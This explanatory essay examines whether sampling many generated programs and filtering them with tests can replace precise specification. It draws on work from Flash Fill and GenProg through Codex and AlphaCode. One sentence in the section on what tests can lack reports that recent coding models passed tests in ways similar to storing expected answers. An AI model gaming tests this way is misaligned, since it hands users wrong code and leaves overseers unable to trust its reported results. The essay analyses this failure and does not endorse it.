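# Sampling many programs and filtering them by tests: can computing power replace precise specification?

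## Tests as a stand-in for saying what a program should do

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. One long-standing method is search, in which a machine produces many possible programs, runs each on a few inputs with known answers, and discards every program that gets one wrong. Since about 2021, large language models trained on huge amounts of text and code have been writing the programs, and a user can now get thousands of attempts at a single request.

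Computers carry out instructions literally, so programming has always meant saying exactly what one wants. If a machine can try ten thousand programs and a handful of tests can pick out the good ones, the user may no longer need to be so exact. Or someone may still need to be just as exact when writing the tests.

*Intent* is what the user wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is any written statement of what a program must do, in prose, examples, tests or logic. A *test* is an input or sequence of actions, with a check on what the program does in response. An *oracle* is whatever supplies the right output for a given input, such as a person or an existing program. A *candidate* is a program that a model or search procedure produces for a request. A *verifier* is any automatic check that accepts or rejects candidates, such as a test suite or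 a proof checker, and *filtering* means discarding every candidate that fails the available tests. A verifier produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong program and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one.

Tests can already stand in for a program almost entirely. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) released whenwords, a software library that contains no code. It has only a written description and tests for five functions, which turn timestamps into phrases like "3 hours ago", and a coding model writes the code from these. Breunig got working versions in seven programming languages and, with a bit more trouble, in Excel formulas.

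### The middle value of a list

Suppose a user asks for a program to "return the middle value of a list" and supplies two tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, and [5] should give 5. One of the model's candidates returns the value in the middle position. That is a fair reading of the request, but it gives 1 on the first test, so filtering removes it. Three other candidates pass both tests, though one returns the median, one the mean, and one the last element.

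Programs that return the median, the mean or the last element all pass. Given [3, 1, 2], all three return 2. The test on [5] doesn't distinguish them, because almost any sensible operation on a single number returns that number. Sampling ten thousand more candidates would not help, because it would produce more programs of each kind, all of which would pass the tests.

Adding a test that requires an output of 2 for [2, 9, 1] rules out programs that return the mean (4) or the last element (1).

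| Candidate | [3, 1, 2] | [5] | [2, 9, 1] | [1, 2, 3, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last element | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median, averaging the middle two | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Median, taking the lower | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Median, taking the upper | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The last column shows a different problem. A list of four numbers has no single middle, so 2, 2.5 and 3 are all reasonable answers for [1, 2, 3, 10]. Python's *statistics* module has a separate function for each, and its documentation recommends the lower or upper version when the answer should be a member of the data, which makes sense for shoe sizes, for instance. Search can reveal the disagreement by running the surviving programs on this list, but it can't resolve it, because each program is right under some reading of the request and somebody has to choose which reading to use.

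In practice, the model's training often determines the choice. Most people who want a median want the kind that averages the two middle values, so most candidates will probably do that. This adds precision without extra work from the user, but only about what people usually mean. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. A typical model keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user who wanted every repeated number removed entirely would expect [1, 3, 4], but gets code that looks fine and returns something else.

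### What a set of tests can lack

Most obviously, tests can miss errors on inputs that nobody tried. A program that returns the second-smallest number (or the only number, if there is one) passes all three tests above but wrongly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. A program could also pass by storing the expected answers, and coding models from 2025 and 2026 have passed tests in similar ways.

Tests can also miss honest mistakes that appear only on inputs nobody thought to check. D'Aprano (2013) gives an example in *PEP 450*, the proposal for Python's statistics module. A short home-made function uses the textbook formula for variance, a measure of how spread out numbers are, and correctly returns 7.5 for [1, 2, 4, 5, 8]. Adding a trillion to every number doesn't change the spread, but the function then returns 0. When the shifted list is repeated a hundred times, the function returns about minus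 1.2 billion, though a variance can never be negative. The formula is mathematically correct, but the computer's rounding makes the results wrong. More tests would have caught this if somebody had thought to include large numbers.

Tests can also miss requirements that nobody wrote down. A candidate program could find the median by trying every possible ordering of the list until it hits the sorted one. It would pass tests on three numbers almost instantly, because they have only six orderings, but fifteen numbers have about 1.3 trillion. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, relays a similar case from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and get 4. A time limit would catch that problem, but Kaner also asks about the contents of memory, the hard disk, and whether the program sent something to the printer. The file documenting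 the diagnostic commands for a single Hewlett-Packard printer runs to 8,506 lines. Running a diagnostic also changes the state of the machine, so a tester can't simply check everything after each run.

Some unwritten requirements can't be tested by checking a program's output, such as whether another programmer can read the code or reuse it in a different project. A test that checks only the returned number would also pass a candidate that gets the number right but reorders the user's own list by sorting it in place.

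The remaining gap is a decision the user hasn't made. It can look like an unwritten requirement, but with an unwritten requirement the user already knows the answer. Lahiri's user may know which duplicates should go and simply not have said so, in which case one question would settle it. The person who asked for a middle value may never have thought about lists of even length, or about what an empty list should give. If so, they have no answer to give until the question comes up. Python raises an error for an empty list, but another user might prefer zero or a blank. Fred Brooks thought such undecided questions were normal in software. In a passage that No Fluff Just Stuff's *Silver Bullets* (2008) quotes, he called it impossible for a client to specify a modern product completely and correctly "before trying some versions of the product."

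### Somebody has to know the answer

The test on [2, 9, 1] worked because a person could sort three numbers in their head, but for many programs nobody can work out the correct output that way. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. It observes that nearly four decades of advances in generating test inputs automatically had not addressed how to check the outputs. A machine can produce a million lists overnight, but none of them can test correctness without the right answer, or at least a way to reject wrong ones.

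According to Kaner, testers assumed until the early 1980s that a proper test compares the result with a known expected result, but Elaine Weyuker then argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that such an oracle is rarely attainable in practice and may not exist. Testers instead have partial oracles, which let them reject some wrong results without knowing the right one. For example, few people know 1.465732 × 2.74312 offhand, but anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

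Barr and colleagues put this formally. An oracle *D* takes a record *a* of what went into a program and what came out, and returns true or false; it need not cover every input. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that covers everything and is always right. *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that whatever it accepts is correct, and complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that it accepts whatever is correct. In general no oracle has both properties. Take a rule that accepts any middle value lying between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. It never rejects a right answer, so it is complete, but it accepts 4 for [2, 9, 1]. A rule that insists on 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10], when the user would have been happy with 2 or 2.5, errs the other way and produces false negatives. (Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" with the meanings swapped, so it pays to check which convention a paper follows.)

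Oracles sometimes come from a formal specification, though Barr and colleagues note that practitioners often write no specification at all. Others come from general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. An existing program can also serve as a *reference implementation*, whose behaviour everyone agrees to treat as correct. If the user wants whatever Python's median function returns, running that function gives the answers to any number of tests, including the awkward cases that D'Aprano and the Python developers settled years ago.

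Known relationships between answers can help too. D'Aprano's checks on the variance function worked this way, since a negative variance is wrong whatever the correct value is. Reordering a list should not change its middle value, and testing for this rejects the last-element program without anybody working out an answer. The mean program still passes. Flipping the sign of every number should presumably flip the sign of the result, and testing for that rejects the second-smallest program on longer lists. But it also rejects the lower median, which gives 2 on [1, 2, 3, 10] and −3 on the flipped list. Whether that rejection is a false negative depends on whether the user wants the lower median, which the user has yet to decide.

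One shortcut for writing tests is to run the program and record what it does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that two older test generators, *EvoSuite* and *Randoop*, write tests this way and so assume that the current code is correct. For the mean program, this method would produce a test with 4 as the correct output for [2, 9, 1], and the test would look just like one a careful user wrote. Two oracles can therefore look identical but deserve quite different trust. For this reason, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on oracles that language models supply, focuses mainly on the source of an oracle's authority.

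When there is no other way to check a program's output, a person has to judge whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues point out that the time this takes depends on the inputs. Arbitrary machine-made data takes longer to understand than recognisable data, so the tests that are easiest to generate can take the longest to check.

### Does search save the effort or move it?

On one view, abundant search reduces the need for a precise specification, because recognising a good result is easier than describing it in advance. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei says good test coverage makes code fast to check too, once somebody has prepared the tests. In *Verifiability* (November 2025),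 Karpathy argues that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while software made by training neural networks against an objective automates what they can verify. Sampling programs and filtering them is a different procedure, but it relies on a similar assumption, that a good enough check can replace a full description.

Brooks's remark about clients also supports this side. If people find out what they want by trying versions, a machine that produces versions easily is what they need.

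The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, though. A layperson can see that photographs load, but Kaner's list is about requirements like keeping private messages private or handling a hundred times the traffic. Wei grants that some things, such as certain data-processing programs, take as long to check as to make, and that others take longer.

The opposing view is that the effort of specifying a program moves into writing its tests. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks argued that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the underlying concept, and that writing it out as code is easier. If so, a machine that writes the code removes only the easier part. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, treat test suites as input-output specifications that are typically inadequate. Davis (2022), in *A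 short comment on AlphaCode*, argued that AlphaCode, a system that generated up to a million candidate programs per programming-contest problem, depended completely on the worked examples that people had written for each problem.

Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a document precise enough to yield a working program reliably has to turn into something like code. The post examines Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating coding agents, which OpenAI offers as a document from which an agent can build the software. Gonzalez found database layouts, retry formulas and actual code in it. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after fixes it still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

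That is only one attempt, in a fairly unusual language, and Breunig's library is a success, though a much smaller one. The Symphony document is also only a sixth as long as the code that ships with it, which would have been a considerable saving in length if it had worked. Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a data format with a very detailed specification and a public test suite. Most implementations still don't fully conform to the specification. This shows how hard a precise document is to follow, but it is weaker evidence about filtering, because a filter using that suite would have rejected any implementation that failed it.

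Whether search saves effort depends largely on how many decisions a user must make before the surviving candidates all do what that user wants, and on whether making them one at a time, with examples in view, is easier than writing them all down beforehand. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that generates several candidates, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a proposed answer to approve or reject. For a program that finds the middle value of a list, it might show 2.5 as the answer for [1, 2, 3, 10], then drop the candidates that don't fit the user's reply. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to answer yes or no, which supports the view that search saves effort, but their answers can also be seen as the specification, which a person still had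 to supply. The tasks were benchmark problems, and Lahiri warns that finding the disagreements means sampling many plausible programs, which takes a lot of computation once the code is large.

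## Before 2021: searching for programs that pass given examples

### Filling in a spreadsheet from one or two examples

People specified programs by example long before language models could write them. For *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied Excel help forums and found that users most often explained what they wanted by giving a few example inputs and outputs. The back-and-forth that followed could take days. In one thread, a user wanted to extract codes like 865-000-0000 from long, messy lines. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after "]", which failed on a line with no bracket. A second program, which worked outwards from the first hyphen, failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. A third, which looked for the pattern ???-???-????, worked on everything in the spreadsheet.

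Gulwani wrote a tool to do the expert's job in seconds, and Microsoft later built it into Excel as Flash Fill. The user types one or two outputs and the tool fills in the rest of the column. Many programs fit so few examples. To get 706 from 425-706-7709, a program could take the second number, the second-last block of letters or digits, or everything between the first and last hyphens. Given 1-425-706-7709, those three programs return 425, 706 and 425-706.

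Part of the missing precision comes from the small language that the tool writes its programs in. These programs can do little more than cut pieces out of the input, add fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step, and treat differently formatted inputs differently. The language is so restricted that, instead of sampling, the tool can work out the whole set of programs that give the right output for each example, apart from some with complicated loops. It stores each set in a compact form, then keeps the programs that the sets have in common. If no single program fits all the examples, as with dates that use slashes in one row and dots in another, it sorts the examples into groups and learns a rule for telling the groups apart.

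The rest comes from a ranking that puts simple programs first. Programs rank higher if they have fewer pieces, use patterns instead of fixed character positions, and copy text from the input instead of storing it in the program. Gulwani admits that some of these choices are subjective but says they work well. They are the designer's guesses about what spreadsheet users tend to want, made once for all users.

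When the surviving programs give different results for a cell, the tool shows the top-ranked result and highlights the cell, so the user only has to settle differences that affect their own data. In the forum thread, it didn't matter whether each "?" stood for a digit or for any character, because both versions gave the same results on that spreadsheet. On more than 100 test tasks, the tool never needed more than four rounds of examples, and one round was usually enough if the user started with an example of each format.

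A program can still be right for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder, and gave examples that kept the count for those pages and put zero for the others. The tool's program got every row right, but it did so by checking whether the address had six slashes, not whether it contained the word "pictures". Only the picture pages happened to have six. The program would have wrongly counted visits to a publications page filed one folder deeper. That hardly matters for a one-off job on a list the user can look through, but it would matter a lot if the program ran every week on new addresses.

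### Tests to reject candidates, a proof to accept one

Many programs must work on inputs that nobody will inspect. For these, researchers asked for a full specification and used tests mainly to save time. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), the programmer writes a *sketch*, a program with gaps, and a separate specification of what the finished program must do. A synthesizer then fills the gaps. Solar-Lezama calls this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis in *Program sketching* (2012).

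Let σ(*P*, *x*) mean that program *P* meets the specification on input *x*. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a method with two parts. The first finds a candidate *P* for which σ(*P*, *x*) holds on a few inputs. The second searches for any input on which σ(*P*, *x*) is false. If it finds one, that input is added to the few and the process repeats. If a solver proves that no such input exists, *P* is correct.

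Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The specification is that the result must equal one of them and be no smaller than either. The search starts with the input (3, 1), and the first candidate might always return *a*. It passes, but the solver finds that it fails on (1, 3). The next candidate returns *a* if *a* is more than 2, and *b* otherwise. It passes both tests, but the solver finds that it fails on (3, 5). The third returns *a* if *a* is more than *b*, and *b* otherwise, and the solver proves that it is correct for every input. The search needed only three tests, and the solver, rather than a person, came up with the two that exposed mistakes.

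These methods use tests because proving a program correct is slow. *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024) describes the full check as often requiring a lot of computation, and uses past counterexamples to discard candidates that are bound to fail in the same way.

The difference in speed is clearest in STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, built to find faster versions of short pieces of machine code. On a blog, the computer scientist Regehr translates the paper's title as "randomized search for fast machine code". The user supplies a program that already works, and STOKE proceeds as follows:

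1. It runs the original program on random inputs and records the results as tests, 32 by default.
2. It starts from a random sequence of instructions and makes a random edit, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one.
3. It runs the edited version on the tests and counts the bits of output that differ from the original's, with penalties for errors such as illegal memory access.
4. It keeps any edit that lowers this score. It also keeps an edit that raises the score by *d* points with probability *e*^(−0.1*d*), so one that makes things seven points worse survives about half the time. This helps the search get out of dead ends.
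5. When the score reaches zero, a theorem prover looks for any starting state that would make the two programs behave differently. If it finds one, that state becomes a new test.
6. STOKE then searches again from programs that match the original, this time with estimated running time in the score, and finally times the best results on real hardware.

STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but well under 100 proofs. For a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, it found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimised output of gcc, a standard compiler, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

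Counting wrong bits works when a partly right program gives partly right output. Schkufza and colleagues show how it can fail with the example of rounding a number up to the next power of two, where a program that always returns zero is only one bit off on each test. That program scores very well but is no closer to a working one. The prover would reject it, but the search could easily get stuck on it.

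Weak tests do little harm in these systems, because the prover still checks every candidate that passes them. But the prover needs a complete specification. STOKE uses the original program, and *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that counterexample-guided synthesis also started out with a reference program as its specification. In both cases, someone had already written a program with the right behaviour, and the system searched for another program that behaved the same way.

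### Repairing programs with only tests to go on

Researchers working on automatic program repair mostly relied on test suites, because a program with a bug can't be its own reference implementation, at least for the inputs that trigger the bug. They took a program that failed at least one test, generated thousands of small changes, or *patches*, and accepted one that made every test pass.

The best-known system was GenProg. It first picks out statements that seem likely to be at fault. It then deletes, adds and replaces code at random, copying any new code from elsewhere in the same program (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2017, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*). GenProg scores each version by the tests it passes, makes new versions from the better ones, and stops when one passes them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs.

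In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the 414 patches that the developers had reported. Only 110, covering 18 bugs, passed the test suites, and only five, covering two bugs, were correct.

Most of the 304 failures got through because of carelessly written checks. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A bad enough patch could crash the script, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

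Those mistakes are easy to correct, but nearly all of the 110 patches that actually passed were wrong too. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them only removed functionality. Often one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One bug in libtiff was in a safety check, and the patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code. Patches for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

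Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how well deletion alone could repair bugs. It can only remove statements, return early from a function, or force a condition to be always true or always false. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

The same test suites had worked well enough for human developers, who knew much of the specification without having it written down. A developer knows what a feature is for and wouldn't delete it to make one test pass, so nobody had needed a test to prevent that.

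Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong, and after two more tests were added it produced none. The tests now filtered properly, but GenProg could generate almost no correct patches. A later system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. GenProg's score also did little to guide the search. Usually only one test failed at first, so a version got no credit for progress until it passed every test.

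Other programs and repair tools gave similar results. Martinez and colleagues ran three systems, including Java versions of GenProg and Kali, on 224 real bugs in Java programs and found passing patches for 47 of them. They examined 84 patches by hand and judged 11 correct and 61 wrong, but lacked the expertise to judge the other 12. The 11 patches covered nine bugs, though that count may be too high, because later tests and a second review showed that three of the accepted patches were wrong. This kind of failure, in which a patch passes the tests used to select it but doesn't behave as people wanted, became known as *patch overfitting*.

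### A bigger search found fewer correct repairs

If GenProg could hardly generate any correct patches, a natural next step was to search more widely. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, tried this with SPR and a related system, Prophet. They used 69 of the same 105 bugs, leaving out 36 that had turned out to be deliberate changes to what the program did. They varied the number of statements the systems could change and the kinds of changes allowed, which gave 16 search spaces for each bug.

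For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch, and no search space contained more than four for any bug. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. In PHP, though, they outnumbered correct patches only by tens to one, and for three of its bugs every passing patch was correct. PHP had 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the study. This is only one program, but the result is what one would expect if better tests filter out more wrong patches.

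The largest search space contained roughly twelve times as many patch templates as the standard one. The table shows what each system found first within 12 hours for the bugs that had a correct patch in the search space.

| | SPR, standard | SPR, largest | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch was correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
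| First passing patch was wrong | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet's correct repairs fell from 15 to six. Prophet missed some repairs because it ran out of time. Faster computers would help with those, but not with the 11 bugs for which it first found a wrong patch that passed the tests. With more time it could have collected every passing patch, but somebody would still have had to pick the right one from among very many.

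### What generated tests could and couldn't fix

A machine can also write more tests. Yu and colleagues tried this on the same 224 Java bugs with a repair tool called Nopol, which changes or adds conditions in the code. They generated the tests with EvoSuite, which this time recorded the behaviour of buggy programs. In their example, an addition function subtracts by mistake when the first number is 10. From 5 + 5, the generator makes a good test that expects 10. From 10 + 8, it makes a test that expects 2, and any patch that passes it has to keep the bug.

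To deal with this, Yu and colleagues added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any that kept Nopol from finding a patch within a time limit. Such a test probably contradicted one written by a person.

Nopol found patches for 42 of the bugs. In 19 cases the patch broke something that used to work, and the generated tests reduced the damage in 16 of them. In 13 cases the patch fixed the bug for some inputs but not others. In those 13, the generated tests helped twice, made things worse twice, and otherwise changed nothing. The generator's only oracle was the old program, which is a good reference for behavior that already worked but gives the wrong answer for inputs affected by the bug.

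Knowing the correct outputs wouldn't have been enough either. Yu and colleagues judged the patches against outputs from the developers' own corrected programs. Even so, 14 of Nopol's original patches passed every generated test but turned out to be wrong when the researchers read them, because the generator had never tried an input that would have exposed the mistake.

### Information from outside the tests

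Both Qi and colleagues and Long and Rinard concluded that repair systems needed information beyond the test suite. Prophet already used some, from a model trained on patches that programmers had written for other bugs. It searches the same patches as SPR and runs the same tests, but the model determines which patches it tries first. In the standard search space, Prophet correctly repaired 15 of a possible 19 bugs, and SPR repaired 11. The difference is small, but 15 is impressive given that wrong patches far outnumbered correct ones among those that passed. SPR's order also used outside knowledge, in rules that its designers wrote by hand.

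Other systems used information from sources other than the given examples. ClearView monitors a program during normal use, learns which conditions always hold, and generates patches that restore them during an attack. It blocked nine of ten attacks after trying at most three patches for each, though Qi and colleagues could confirm only four of the patches as correct. CodePhage repaired ten bugs in seven applications by copying missing code from other programs. AutoFix-E relies on formal conditions that programmers write alongside their code. Yu and colleagues describe one project that asked people for the correct outputs for generated inputs, and another that rejected any patch that caused crashes or memory errors.

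Some of these methods give the user more work, such as writing formal conditions or answering questions. Prophet and CodePhage reuse other programmers' work instead. This adds no work for the user, but like Flash Fill's ranking, it can only help with what programs usually need. Long and Rinard thought this kind of reuse could go much further. In 2016 they suggested several directions, including machine learning that would draw on large code repositories to "recognize or even automatically generate correct code".

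## 2021 to 2023: a million samples per contest problem

Five years after Long and Rinard suggested learning from large code repositories, OpenAI trained a language model on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes this model, Codex, which wrote functions from short descriptions of them. Unlike Flash Fill or GenProg, Codex could write almost any kind of short program, and could write a different version each time.

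### Solved if any attempt passes

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems they wrote by hand, with about eight tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it made 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed all the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

These figures are values of *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* candidates is correct. Drawing exactly *k* candidates gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew *n* = 200, counted the number *c* that passed the tests, and worked out the chance that a random *k* of the 200 would include at least one of those:

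pass@*k* = the average over all problems of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen candidates are wrong. Suppose two of the 200 candidates pass, which means the model is wrong 99 times out of 100. It gets 1% of the credit for the problem when *k* is 1, but 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 75%, when *k* is 100.

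That credit is useful only if someone can identify a correct candidate. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of picking the best candidate with an oracle that already knows the tests. A programmer who uses Codex to autocomplete a line has no such oracle. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts. When the researchers picked one of the 100 by the model's confidence, without running any tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

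### From a million programs to ten submissions

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, did not have that oracle. Li, Choi and colleagues built it for programming contests, in which people have about three hours to solve five to ten problems (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). Each problem has a written statement and at least one worked example. Contestants can test their programs on these examples, called *visible tests*, as often as they like. The judge runs each submission on *held-out tests*, which contestants can't see, and wrong submissions carry a penalty.

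One problem, "Backspace", gives two strings of letters, *s* and *t*. You type *s* from left to right, but in place of any letter you may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must determine whether you can end up with *t*. From "ababa" you can get "ba" but not "bb". AlphaCode solved this by comparing the two strings backwards from their last letters, a method that isn't in the problem statement.

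AlphaCode starts by sampling up to a million programs for a problem. Its largest model has 41 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the samples would be of little use if they were near-copies of one program, so AlphaCode generates half in Python and half in C++, and puts a random difficulty rating and random topic labels in each prompt. The labels affect how many correct solutions the model finds. On a problem about prime numbers, it found 29 with the label "number theory" and nine with "brute force".

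Next, AlphaCode runs every program on the examples and discards those that fail, about 99% of the total. On roughly a tenth of problems, no program passes. On many others, tens of thousands pass, but AlphaCode may submit only ten.

To choose among the surviving programs, AlphaCode has a second model write new inputs for the problem. This model doesn't supply the right outputs, though other researchers soon had models write those too. AlphaCode runs the programs on 50 of the new inputs and clusters programs that give the same outputs. In the middle-value example, the input [2, 9, 1] would separate the last-element, mean and median programs even if no one knew which was right. AlphaCode then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on.

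Li and colleagues found that this order worked best. They suggest the reason is that correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways. Among 1,000 survivors, for example, 20 might be correct and the other 980 wrong in 300 different ways, with about three programs for each. Ten random picks would include a correct program about 18% of the time. The first pick from the largest cluster would probably be correct.

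This amounts to a vote among the samples. If most of them are based on the same misreading of the statement, the largest cluster will be too. The user in Lahiri's example who wanted every repeated number removed entirely would get the wrong program from such a vote. Nine more submissions give programs based on a less common reading some chance, but only because a judge can reject the first.

The table gives the share of 117 validation problems that the 41-billion-parameter model solved within ten submissions.

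| Samples per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Filtering and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With clustering, 100,000 samples did as well as a million without it. With neither filtering nor clustering, extra samples didn't help, because ten programs picked at random from a large set are no better than ten from a small one. Even with both, each gain of a few percentage points took ten times as many samples.

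Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode's programs in ten December 2021 contests on Codeforces, a programming contest site, after the contests had ended. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, about level with the median contestant. When they removed the limit of ten submissions, its average rank improved to the top 48.8%. In one run without the limit, AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions to one of the easiest problems before a correct one. In another, with the same samples in a different order and new inputs for clustering, it made only seven wrong submissions first. The samples included the correct program both times, and the difficulty was in selecting it.

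### How much filtering can improve the odds

The examples weren't enough because filtering by them multiplies the share of correct programs by at most 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of samples that pass the examples. If *c* is the share of samples that are correct and every correct program passes, the share of correct programs among the survivors is *c*/*s*. If some correct programs fail, it is lower.

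On the problems that the 41-billion-parameter model solved, 1.47% of samples passed the examples on average, so 1/*s* is about 68. If one sample in 10,000 is correct, then at best one survivor in 147 is correct, and ten random survivors have about a 7% chance of including a correct one. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it does not change *c* or *s*, so a typical survivor is no more likely to be correct.

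The figure of 68 comes from an average in the paper, but *s* varied enormously between problems. The average over all problems, solved or not, was 0.73%, which gives a bound of 137. On a problem where one sample in 100,000 passes, filtering could in principle improve the odds by a factor of 100,000, so examples that are hard to pass by accident are much more useful than easy ones.

Chen and colleagues had already measured the effect on a smaller scale. For each problem in APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, they drew 1,000 programs from Codex and kept those that passed three examples from the problem statement.

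| APPS problems | One program, no filtering | One program after filtering | Any of 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

Filtering raised the success rate about 5 times on the introductory problems, 19 times on the interview problems and 150 times on the hardest. It solved most of the problems that at least one of the 1,000 samples solved. But some of those successes were probably false positives. Li and colleagues read a sample of programs that one of their own models had written for APPS and that had passed all the tests, and found that 60% were wrong.

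### The contest problem as an unusually complete specification

A contest problem is specified far more exactly than most requests for software. In the data Li and colleagues collected, the median statement is 1,628 characters long and the median solution is 606. The statement for "Backspace" gives the maximum length of each string, the layout of the input and the exact words to print, and it allows either "yes" or "YES". It also rules out empty strings, so nobody has to decide how to handle them. The person who asked for a middle value left several such questions open.

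AlphaCode relied on this detail. In one experiment, Li and colleagues removed parts of the statements and drew 1,024 samples per problem from a smaller model. It solved 13.8% of the problems with the full statement, 10.4% without the worked examples in the prompt, and 4.8% without the section giving the format and limits of the input and output.

They also reworded a single problem, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. With the clear wording, 17.1% of samples were correct. When they replaced "product" with the vague word "function", only 0.03% were, about 570 times fewer. Still, 0.03% of 50,000 samples is about 15 correct programs. In principle, a much larger search with good examples to filter on could make up for the missing word, but on this problem it would take hundreds of times as much computation.

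The problem statements leave out how to solve the problem, so the search had to find a method. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, says in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that inventing the algorithm is the most difficult part even of simple contest problems, and that AlphaCode exceeded expectations. One problem defines the right answer exactly, through a story about a schoolgirl who keeps combining the numbers in a sequence. When Li and colleagues gave away the method by replacing the story with the one-line calculation that solves the problem, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 55%.

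People had also supplied precision in the tests. *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system for setting contest problems, says a good test suite needs every small input where feasible, large random inputs, and inputs designed to make common wrong approaches or slow programs fail. Setters also need a program that checks whether each test input obeys the rules of the problem, and another to judge answers when a problem has several correct ones. Even experts make mistakes in this work. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the main university contest.

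Specifications written in formal logic can also accept wrong answers. *VeriContest* (2026) gives formal specifications for problems from contest and interview-practice sites. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. An early version of its specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

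AlphaCode also relied on what it learned in training. After learning from code on GitHub, its models trained on more than 13,000 contest problems with roughly 12 million human submissions, each labelled right or wrong. A smaller model that skipped this second stage solved none of the validation problems, even with 13,000 samples per problem. Li and colleagues checked for copying and found that the code AlphaCode shared with its training data was mostly routine, such as code for reading the input, so it seems to have learned methods more than finished answers.

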